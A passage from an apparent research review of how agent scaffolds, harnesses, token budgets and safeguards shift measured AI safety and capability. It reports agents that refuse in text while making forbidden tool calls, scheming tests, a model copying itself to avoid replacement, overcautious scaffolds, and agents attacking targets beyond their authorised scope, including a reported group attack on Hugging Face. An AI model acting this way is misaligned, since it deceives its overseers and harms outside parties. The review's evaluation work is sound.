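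An earlier pilot with 50 items per condition shows how much such estimates can vary. Between the pilot and the larger experiment, the measured effect of the strictest bias instructions on BBQ accuracy went from +4.0 to −2.3 pp for Opus and from −22.0 to −13.0 pp for GPT-5.2, but stayed nearly the same for DeepSeek (−12.0 and −12.3 pp).

### Trials in production frameworks

Because most developers build their scaffolds with existing software, Gringras ran trials in three popular frameworks: LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Each trial also had only 50 items, so the exact figures should be read with the same caution as the pilot's.

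The most useful result is from the LangChain comparison, where map-reduce lowered the score by 4 percentage points when the workers saw the original question, compared with 28 points for Gringras's own version. On 50 items, these are net losses of 2 and 14 safe answers, as expected under the missing-information argument.

A difference of 12 items out of 50 is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the two scaffolds also had different prompts and code, so we can't be sure that access to the question caused it. The trial used only DeepSeek, which had one of the two largest map-reduce losses in the main experiment. The result may overstate how much access to the question would help other models.

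Other trials are consistent with the results on review instructions. The March version reports that a LangChain chain that only passed the question along gave the same answers as direct calls, while a chain with strong bias-checking instructions lost 24 percentage points. The framework itself seems not to have lowered the score in that case.

The CrewAI trial tested whether another agent could recover the accuracy lost by adding a bias checker. The system with two agents got 42 of 50 BBQ items right. The system with a third agent, which decided whether to accept the checker's objection, got 48. On 150 items, the advantage shrank from 12 to 8 percentage points (88.7% with the third agent and 80.7% without it).

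The adjudicator reversed 26 of the 29 cases in which the checker had wrongly objected to a correct answer, and it introduced no new errors. All 29 were items whose passage contained the answer. Without those 26 reversals, the three-agent system would have got about 71% right, well below the two-agent system, so the two systems probably differed in more than the extra agent. Gringras cautions that the reversals may not be what caused the improvement.

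### Which explanations have support

Based on the logs, the restored options and the LangChain trial, the best-supported cause of the lower score is that workers answer without information they need. Longer reasoning is an unlikely cause, as is making several calls by itself. Review instructions can change scores a great deal, but mainly in scaffolds that include a review step.

However, missing options alone can't explain the lower score. The control questions about AI are multiple choice and went through the same scaffold, yet their average accuracy did not fall significantly, and neither did the average sycophancy score. The effect must depend on what other information a worker needs. A sub-question about whether a model uses a certain internal mechanism can contain everything required to answer it, but the answer to a sub-question about Walter and Dev often depends on a passage that the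 worker may not have.

The loss on TruthfulQA was the largest and is harder to explain. Its questions are short and have no accompanying passage, so a splitter could easily pass one on complete, and models did slightly better on them without answer options. The splitter may damage the question by rewriting it. For example, it might turn a question about what happens to people who crack their knuckles into "How does knuckle cracking cause arthritis?", and a worker could then describe a mechanism for an effect that doesn't exist. The reducer might also match a worker's loosely worded note to the wrong option. The experiments so far don't test either idea.

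Unfamiliar inputs may also contribute to the loss, as Gringras suggests, because the workers' prompts look different from direct calls. We can't tell from the format experiments how much of the loss this accounts for.

It is also unclear why restoring the options helped some models much more than others. One model recovered nearly all of its loss, another recovered 40%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Separating the remaining explanations would require running the same items in the same session with four kinds of worker prompt: the sub-question alone, the sub-question with the options, the sub-question with the full original question, and the sub-question with unrelated text of the same length. The prompt with unrelated text would show whether the options help because of their content or only because they change the prompt.

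## Tests of agents that take actions

The experiments so far scored what a model wrote. An agent with email access can also send a confidential file to the wrong person, and a responsible-sounding report to its user doesn't reduce the harm. Question-and-answer items cannot measure such harm because they give the model no way to take actions.

Researchers test these agents in two main ways. Some run one model on the same tasks in several configurations, for example with and without tools. Others run many models in one configuration and rank them. Only the first method measures the scaffold's effect, because a ranking can show that agents behave badly but not how much of that behaviour comes from the scaffold.

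### The same request in chat and with tools

The simplest comparison is between a model's response to a harmful request in an ordinary chat and its response to a matching request when it has tools that could carry it out. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for five open-weight models, using requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. With tools, a model could place a trade, fetch a patient's record or change a student's grade. A program checked every tool call against 20 rules, such as a ban on requesting protected data, and a model judge decided whether each chat reply was a refusal.

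Each model received 384 harmful requests in both forms. The last column of the table follows from the other three by arithmetic.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 48% |
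| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 14% |

Once models had tools, they made unsafe calls on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Llama made an unsafe call about half as often on requests it had refused in chat as on those it had not, so its chat refusals somewhat predict its behavior with tools. Qwen's predict very little, since it made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused and 62% of the others.

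These figures count only changes for the worse, so they do not measure a net effect as Gringras's risk difference does. Mistral failed to refuse 56.5% of the harmful requests in chat but made an unsafe call on 35.4% of them with tools. By the same comparison, Gemma and Command R also did less harm with tools, Llama did slightly more and Qwen did far more. The comparison is rough because a model with tools could give harmful help in words without calling any of them, and the program would count that as safe.

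Some of the mismatch would probably appear without any tools. Models often change their answer when a tester rewords a request, and the prompts for the tool runs differed in wording as well as in tool access. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this. Their dataset has two phrasings of each request, so it should be possible to check how often a model refuses one phrasing in chat but not the other. Without that figure, we can't say how much of the 10–52% comes from the tools. Also, the models only wrote the tool calls, and no system executed them.

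The study also measured the internal signal that Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusal. In four of the five models the signal was weaker when the model had tools, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal to its chat level removed 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. But this was mostly because the models called tools less often, and 80% to 96% of the calls they still made were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool much more than whether the call is safe.

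### Refusing in words while acting

A model can also refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) scored the final text and the tool calls of each run separately, for six models available in February 2026. All 17,496 planned runs had tools, although Gupta and colleagues describe the work as including a plain chat version of each request. The study compares system prompts and can't measure the effect of adding tools.

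Only the last lines of the system prompt changed, while the tools and requests stayed the same. One version added nothing, one told the model to check that an action was authorised, and one encouraged it to call tools first and often. The table gives the share of harmful requests, most of them adversarially worded, on which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Nothing added | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
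|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

A few sentences in the system prompt changed GPT-5.2's result by 57 percentage points. A single result for GPT-5.2 as an agent therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

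Claude's large lead comes mostly from not using tools. With nothing added to the prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. For every model, only 11% to 24% of the runs with at least one tool call were safe. DeepSeek's odd improvement under encouragement also came from calling tools less often, for unclear reasons.

The scoring makes this worse. The simulated tools returned all their data whatever the query, and their descriptions labelled that data as sensitive, so in most domains any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. This rule is strict, but it wrongly flagged only 3.8% of the runs with legitimate requests (14.2% for DeepSeek). A company that wants its agent to do useful work with records would learn more from whether the agent's calls are safe than from how rarely it makes them.

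The mismatch between words and actions was largest for GPT-5.2. When the prompt encouraged tool use, it refused in its final text in 266 runs but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. An evaluator who read only the text would have scored all 266 as safe. Claude had attempted a forbidden call in 7.2% of the runs where its final text was a refusal.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a program that blocked forbidden calls before they ran, which is close to the outside check that Li and Zhao recommend. The models attempted about as many forbidden calls as before, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 points. The system was still safer, because private data reached the final reply less often, by 6 points for Claude and up to 31 for GLM.

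### What the agent did before the harmful request

Most agent tests present the harmful request as the first task of a session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) examines whether an agent responds differently after it has done some ordinary work.

The study used 16 simulated environments, including a bank account, an email manager and a hospital portal, and 400 harmful requests written for them. Before each request, the agent used the same tools to complete 0 to 20 harmless tasks unrelated to safety, such as checking a balance or listing files. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged from the full record whether the agent had carried out or intended to carry out the harm. The seven models tested are all open-weight, and the figures are averages over three runs.

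| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | Change, 0 to 20 (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 56.3% | 57.8% | +52.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 61.9% | +38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 67.5% | 72.5% | +28.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 78.8% | 79.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 65.7% | 67.4% | +14.3 |
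| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 75.0% | +13.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 91.8% | +8.9 |

Every model became safer. The two Llama models made more than half of their gain after one task, while Qwen3-4B barely improved until the third. Safety also improved on two existing benchmarks, by an average of 23 points on AgentHarm and 8 on Agent-SafetyBench.

This result and the argument that refusal weakens as a run gets longer could both be true, though they seem to conflict. The argument concerns harmless material that accumulates after a harmful request, while the agent is working on it, whereas here the harmless work was finished before the request arrived. An experiment could test this by placing the same harmless tasks before the request in some runs and after it in others.

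To find out why safety rose, Sun and colleagues changed the conversation history. When they kept the user's harmless requests but replaced the agent's replies with an agreeable sentence, random text or nothing, safety still rose on average. It rose less when they kept the replies and replaced the requests. They conclude that exposure to ordinary agent tasks is the main cause, and suggest that such tasks activate an "agent persona" that behaves more cautiously.

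That holds on average, but not for every model. Llama-3.3-70B gained 33 points from a history of entirely blank turns, nearly as much as the 38 it gained from real tasks. Qwen3.5-9B gained 24 from random text on both sides, more than the 14 it gained from real tasks. A blank history made Qwen3-30B 10 points less safe. The persona idea remains a guess, and in some models much of the change may come from not being at the start of a conversation.

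The rewritten histories also show that an agent can get a high safety score by not using its tools. With the agreeable sentence in place of its replies, Llama-3.1-8B reached a safe rate of 92%, compared with 58% after real work. But the same kind of history lowered its score on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, from 78% to 50%. The model had picked up from the conversation that it could answer a task without calling a tool, and an agent that calls no tools does little harm. After real tasks, scores on API-Bank and on BFCL, a harder test with several steps, changed by only −4 to +8 points, so inactivity alone probably does not explain the main result.

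Safety fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, reduced tool-use accuracy much more. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples that mixed refusals of harmful requests with harmless tool use. The model then scored well on all three safety tests, but it largely stopped calling tools, and its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 17.0% on BFCL and from 85.6% to 64.8% on API-Bank. A developer who looked only at the safety scores would have missed this drop. Safety training doesn't always have this effect, since Shen's training on stated limits raised safe completion without making the model overcautious.

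Other remedies were less effective or had worse side effects. A safety instruction in the system prompt made the agents safer at every point in the session, but the gap in safety between new and long sessions remained. Adding examples of refusals to the history made some models refuse legitimate work.

Sun and colleagues recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it meets users. This seems to add little overhead, though more than the almost zero they describe, because the model has to reread the history of those tasks in every later call. Even after 20 tasks, six of the seven models were unsafe on more than a fifth of the requests.

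For scaffold design, the finding matters most when the program starts new contexts. Subagents and map-reduce workers often begin with no history, so they could always be working as if at the start of a session. The study didn't test this. It also included no large commercial models, partly because their providers may filter harmful inputs before the model receives them.

### The same model in different harnesses

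In practice, changing the scaffold often means changing products, since a user can run the same model in several agent harnesses. *SABER* found nearly equal safe rates across three of them. The much larger *ShellBench* comparison by Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) supports this finding. They ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or answering an email from a folder of outdated and conflicting files, for a total of 53,100 runs. More than half of the grading criteria concern safety. For instance, one task requires the agent to use a private calendar entry to pick a clinic appointment without disclosing the entry in its reply.

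Model choice accounted for 75.5% of the variation in safety failures and harness choice for 4.7%. The models ranged from very weak to very strong, which raises the model's share, so the harness can still matter for a given model. An attempt passed if it met every correctness and safety criterion, and average pass rates ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. These averages hide a large difference for Meta's Muse Wonder Full, which passed 56.0% of attempts in the Pi harness and 38.1% in Claude Code.

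Those pass rates are a poor guide to safety because attempts can fail for other reasons. In the restaurant task, 331 of 531 attempts failed only because the agent did not name its sources. OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, ranked first by 0.01 percentage points. The lead author works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, and several co-authors maintain its code.

Other comparisons found larger differences for particular models. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed more work in OpenAI's Codex harness than in OpenClaw but behaved less safely, because it took many more actions. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found clearly different risks when Kimi K2.5 ran in OpenClaw and in a hosted service built on it. The paper suggests that deeper tool use and looser limits explain the difference. This is plausible, but the two systems also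 differ in many other ways.

Switching parts of a scaffold on and off is more informative. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) did this in *ClawsBench* for agents that handle simulated email, calendars, documents and chat. One part was a set of "skills", files that explain how to operate each service. The other was a "meta prompt" of ten rules, five of them about safety, such as never leaking confidential information. With both parts on, agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of safety trials, depending on the model and harness.

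The skills raised the rate of unsafe actions, and the meta prompt offset the increase. The increase makes sense if an agent has to be competent to do damage. Without the skills, agents made over a thousand errors by inventing commands, and an agent that can't operate the email program can't use it to send payroll data to a stranger. A developer who improves an agent's instructions and tests only whether it finishes more tasks may therefore miss a rise in unsafe actions.

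Two limitations make the size of these effects less reliable. Li and colleagues tested only 5 of the 11 model-harness pairings with all four combinations of the two parts. They also wrote the ten rules after studying agents' failures in a pilot on 40 tasks, apparently from the same benchmark, so the rules may help less on tasks that nobody has studied.

### Searching for safer scaffolds

These comparisons all used existing scaffolds, but Rosser and Foerster built a program, AgentBreeder, that searches for new ones. It starts with seven hand-designed scaffolds, including a debate between agents and a simple instruction to reason step by step. A language model alters or combines the best of them, then the program tests the results and repeats the process. The search ran for 20 generations, with 10 new scaffolds in each.

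AgentBreeder optimised scaffolds for ability and safety together. It ran a separate search for each of three ability tests, which covered reading, general knowledge and graduate-level science. It measured safety on one set of harmful prompts, using a model to judge the replies against a list of principles. The scaffolds only answered questions, so the results are evidence about how much scaffold design matters, but not about the safety of agents that take actions.

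The reported 79.4% average improvement in safety is a relative figure, and Rosser and Foerster do not state its baseline. The selected scaffolds from the three searches had safe rates of 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%, and the best hand-designed scaffold had 40.8%. These numbers reproduce the result:

$$\frac{(86.0 + 84.4 + 49.2)/3}{40.8} - 1 = \frac{73.2}{40.8} - 1 \approx 79.4\%$$

The baseline is almost certainly the best of the seven starting scaffolds, not the model called directly. The average gain is 32.4 percentage points, and most of it comes from two of the three searches. It is unknown how the new scaffolds compare with the model called directly.

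The starting scaffolds' safe rates ranged from 18.0% to 40.8%, but some of that spread may be unreliable. The lowest score belonged to a scaffold that assigns roles to agents. In another experiment, which used the same questions with the scoring reversed, its result amounts to a safe rate of 53.6%. That difference of about 36 points is far larger than the published error margin of about 6. The other six scaffolds each changed by less than 8 points between the experiments.

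Excessive refusal was a problem here too. One search produced a scaffold that declined any question outside its field. Its safe rate was 95.2%, but it scored only 49.6% on a helpfulness check, compared with at least 85% for the hand-designed scaffolds. Rosser and Foerster excluded scaffolds like this from the headline result, which is why the third search contributes only 49.2%.

Searching for ability alone changed safety only modestly. A search can also find scaffolds that are less safe than the ones it started from.

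### Tests for scheming

An agent schemes if it appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing an aim that its developers or users would reject. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's example of a model that copies itself to avoid replacement would count as scheming. Their argument against questionnaires is also a reason to vary the agent's situation in tests for scheming.

*SchemeArena* (2026) breaks each scenario into factors that a tester can change separately. It examines when agents scheme of their own accord, which factors let them succeed when guided, and whether knowing they are monitored restrains them. It also compares the agent's written reasoning with its actions to see whether scheming thoughts lead to scheming acts and whether the acts occur without the thoughts. The written reasoning alone would be weak evidence, given how often GPT-5.2 refused in words but acted anyway.

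The agents in *SchemeArena* don't use live tools. GPT-4o generates the result of each call from the tool's description and the agent's input. Using the same simulator for every model and setting keeps the comparison fair, but an agent that detects something artificial about its files might behave differently from one deployed in a company. The models are also fairly old, and the commercial ones are o1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Few tests so far seem to measure scheming while varying the scaffold, so there is the least evidence about how scaffolds affect the most serious risk.

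### Benchmarks with a single configuration

Most of the best-known agent safety benchmarks fix the configuration and change only the model. AgentHarm (2024) gives agents explicitly harmful tasks and records whether they refuse and how much of each task they complete. Agent-SafetyBench (2024) has 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments, many with less obvious dangers, and SafeAgentBench (2024) tests agents that plan household tasks in a simulator. OpenAgentSafety (2025) has 356 workplace tasks with simulated colleagues and users, some of whom mean harm. It reported unsafe behaviour in 51% to 73% of the scenarios where harm was possible, depending on the model.

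Newer models do better on some of these tests, though not by a wide margin. Sun and colleagues measured how often models acted safely at the start of a session. On AgentHarm, the safe rates were 27% and 35% for the two Llama models, which date from 2024, about 65% for Qwen3.5-9B and 76% for Gemma 4 26B. On Agent-SafetyBench, no model scored higher than Gemma's 54%. The models are small or medium-sized, and the AgentHarm judge differs from the original, so these figures can't be added to the 2024 rankings.

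Larger models have trouble too. On *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of 128 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw did what the attacker wanted in 47.7% of cases, although it explicitly detected the risk in 78.9%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the model apparently sometimes detected the risk and went ahead anyway. *HarnessRisk* tested Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 only in OpenClaw, so harnesses can be compared only for the four other models, which it ran in three harnesses each.

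An agent's score on such a benchmark doesn't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Suppose an agent carries out 60% of harmful requests. If the same model gives harmful help with 60% of them in a direct call, the scaffold has added nothing and the developer needs a safer model. If it helps with only 10% in a direct call, the scaffold accounts for the other 50 percentage points, and different prompts or narrower permissions could remove much of the harm.

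When the request itself is harmful, an evaluator can easily add a matched baseline by sending the same request to the model in a plain chat. This is harder for accidents, such as an agent emptying an inbox by mistake, because a model called directly has no access to an inbox. For these tasks, the closest baseline is probably a minimal loop with the same tools, to which the evaluator adds memory, instructions or a checking step one at a time. It would also help to count harmful actions, refusals and plain failures separately, as *SABER* does.

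### Why ReAct barely changed the question scores

Gringras's ReAct scaffold lowered the average safe rate by only 0.8 percentage points, while the system prompts in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment changed every model's result by more than 20 points. The two results are compatible because Gringras's agents could do almost nothing. They rarely used their three harmless tools, and no call could have leaked a record or moved money. Gringras also scored only the final answer, so a harmful call would not have counted.

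The requests also differed. Few of Gringras's items are harmful requests. Those few are in the refusal set, mixed with a larger number of harmless requests, and that was the only set on which ReAct clearly did worse.

None of these studies ran the same harmful requests through a direct call, a loop with harmless tools and a loop with powerful tools. That comparison would separate two explanations for any increase in harm. If harm rose even in the loop with harmless tools, the extra steps and instructions would be weakening the model's refusals. If it rose only with powerful tools, the cause would more likely be the access itself, and a developer could reduce the harm by removing permissions.

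## Capability tests and incidents in real systems

An agent with dangerous tools can do little harm if it can't use them well. A scaffold also changes risk by changing what the model can do. Evaluators measure this with capability tests, which score whether a model completes a task.

### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that designs reasoning tests for AI, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves, and scores higher for using fewer of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

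The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long record with a summary. The table gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

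| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so they slightly overstate the gap at maximum effort and understate it at every other level. Effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. The adapter runs cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for maximum effort.

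OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on these games. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

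OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, and because its figures combine the two changes, we can't tell which mattered more. But ARC Prize's results for Astra are independent evidence that memory settings can have a very large effect. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold had a similar problem, because its workers also had to answer without information that the system had.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol spread through the press, including TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That still puts it about 55 points ahead of Sol, but the other 37 points of the apparent 92-point lead come from the change of harness.

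### Why a weak scaffold understates danger

Nobody is at risk if a tester underrates a model's skill at puzzle games. The same mistake is much more serious in a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, because a developer may use a low score to justify light safeguards. Someone who wants to misuse the model doesn't have to use the tester's scaffold and can try many others. For misuse, the relevant capability of a model $m$ on a task is therefore

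$$C(m) = \max_{s \in S} P(\text{success} \mid m, s),$$

where $S$ is the set of scaffolds an attacker could realistically build. Apart from chance variation, a test in one scaffold can only give a lower bound on $C(m)$. A safe rate measured in the wrong scaffold, by contrast, can be too high or too low.

The number of tokens an agent may use is also part of the configuration. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of raising that limit. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models on five benchmarks in one simple ReAct-style scaffold, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. For each budget $t$, they calculated

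$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $s_i$ is the final credited score of attempt $i$ and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the agent got there within the budget and 0 otherwise.

The larger token budgets raised scores by an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) and 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge in many fields), compared with the limits that published tests typically use. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gain was just 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro (coding) and HealthBench (medicine). The usual limit for SWE-Bench Pro was already about 16 million tokens, which left less to gain, but this can't explain the HealthBench result because the usual limit there was only 16,000 tokens.

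Under the formula, a score cannot fall as the budget grows, because each attempt is scored on its best answer even if the agent later submits a worse one. This is reasonable for a hacking test, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but it overstates performance for a user who cannot tell which answer is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

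They also varied what the scaffold told the agent after each answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent resubmit added 25.2 points if the scaffold revealed whether the answer was right and 9.3 points if it did not. A single line of feedback can therefore raise scores as much as a very large increase in tokens.

A larger token budget can greatly increase a model's measured dangerous capabilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the longest hacking task a model can complete at least 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. For the leading models, this time horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. In one simulated network attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

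A low token cap is most misleading for the hardest tasks, because tasks that take people longer also tend to need more tokens. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a tester who used only the smaller budget would have underestimated both the current danger and how fast it was increasing.

### Comparisons that found little difference

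Better scaffolds don't always produce better scores. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds. These are a plain ReAct loop and Triframe, in which several subagents propose and rate each action before it runs. Critics suspected that commercial coding products would do much better, so METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two such products with its usual scaffolds.

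Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (random redraws of the results). GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary result.

METR compared the commercial products with strong alternatives. It paired Opus with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe because preliminary tests suggested that each model did better in that scaffold. METR also points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its tasks require agents to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the products and the scaffolds perform equally well, but a very large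 advantage for the products seems unlikely on these tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found mostly small differences when it ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in results and the model 2.7%. As with Gringras's data, a factor that explains little of the variance can still matter to an operator. For example, one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi scaffold than in the other two.

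The scaffold can affect token use much more than success rate. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold whose only tool is a command line. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while pass rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points. Under a tight token cap, a model in a scaffold that uses more tokens would reach the limit sooner, which would lower its measured capability.

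Other comparisons found larger effects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that changing the scaffold on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores also rose significantly when Epoch AI overhauled its own version of the test in February 2026. *SWE-bench Verified*, also from Epoch AI, reports that the overhaul changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together, so we can't attribute the rise to the scaffold alone.

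Public leaderboards suggest even bigger effects, but they are weaker evidence. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined SWE-bench entries that used the same model in different scaffolds and found a median spread of 15.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for repeat entries with the same model and scaffold. Teams chose their own scaffolds, tuned them with different amounts of effort and submitted at different times, so differences in their skill may account for some of the extra spread.

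Small samples can also exaggerate the effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate on simulated customer-service tasks varied by 26.7 percentage points across four scaffolds, and ReAct scored lowest for all three models tested. But each result came from only 15 tasks, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks. When the researchers reran one model in the same scaffold, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, half as large a change.

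The results may be mixed because a scaffold matters most when it withholds something the model needs. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's reasoning, and a low token cap stops it from finishing. METR's scaffolds and the commercial products all let the agent act repeatedly and see the results, which may be enough for a capable model to do most of what it can. This doesn't explain some cases, such as Inkling's trouble with Pi.

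An agent can also get the same average score in two scaffolds while completing different tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. Suppose a model completes 5 of 10 hacking tasks in one scaffold and the other 5 in another. It scores 50% in both, but an attacker who can use either scaffold could complete all 10. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators would learn more by counting the tasks that the model completes in at least one scaffold.

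### Safeguards on and off

Companies usually deploy a powerful model with safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or replies. Testers often switch these off to find out what the model itself can do. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Its results, published on 28 September 2026, showed that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's September 2026 report, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on simulated targets outside its authorised scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

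The 29.2% figure is for a pre-release model without cyber classifiers in AISI's simulation. The most similar real deployments are probably a developer's internal work with a new model and tests by trusted outsiders, because both may involve reduced safeguards. The figure is also relevant to what could happen if someone bypassed the classifiers. It does not describe the public product, which has the classifiers on and which most people use for other tasks. It also does not show how much safer the public product is, since that depends on how many of the attacks the classifiers would have stopped.

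A different test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI simulated coding tasks from its internal use of Codex, and its system card reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and, if Sol ran the same number, one per 740 for Sol.

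Astra therefore looks safer than Sol in ordinary coding work and less safe in AISI's simulation. Both results could be right, because the tasks and safeguards were different. A company that wants a coding assistant should give more weight to OpenAI's test, though OpenAI acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. A laboratory that plans to run Astra on cyber tasks without classifiers has more reason to worry about AISI's result.

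To measure what the safeguards contribute, a tester would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without them. The published figures for Astra don't appear to include this comparison. Cartagena and Teixeira's results include one for a much simpler safeguard, the safety reminder that raised GPT-5.2's safe rate from 31% to 73%, but a classifier's effect could be very different. A test of safeguards should also count attempted and completed harm separately, because blocking an action doesn't stop an agent from trying it.

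### Incidents during cyber tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations during cyber evaluations. In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's independent review, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The incident involved two elements of the configuration, the number of agents and the failure to isolate them. Testing a single agent could not have revealed how such a large group would behave.

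According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, safeguards for a model as capable as Astra must cover severe cyber harm from both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. The attack on Hugging Face was the second kind. OpenAI could test whether a given set of safeguards would have stopped it by rerunning the same agents in a sealed simulation with those safeguards on.

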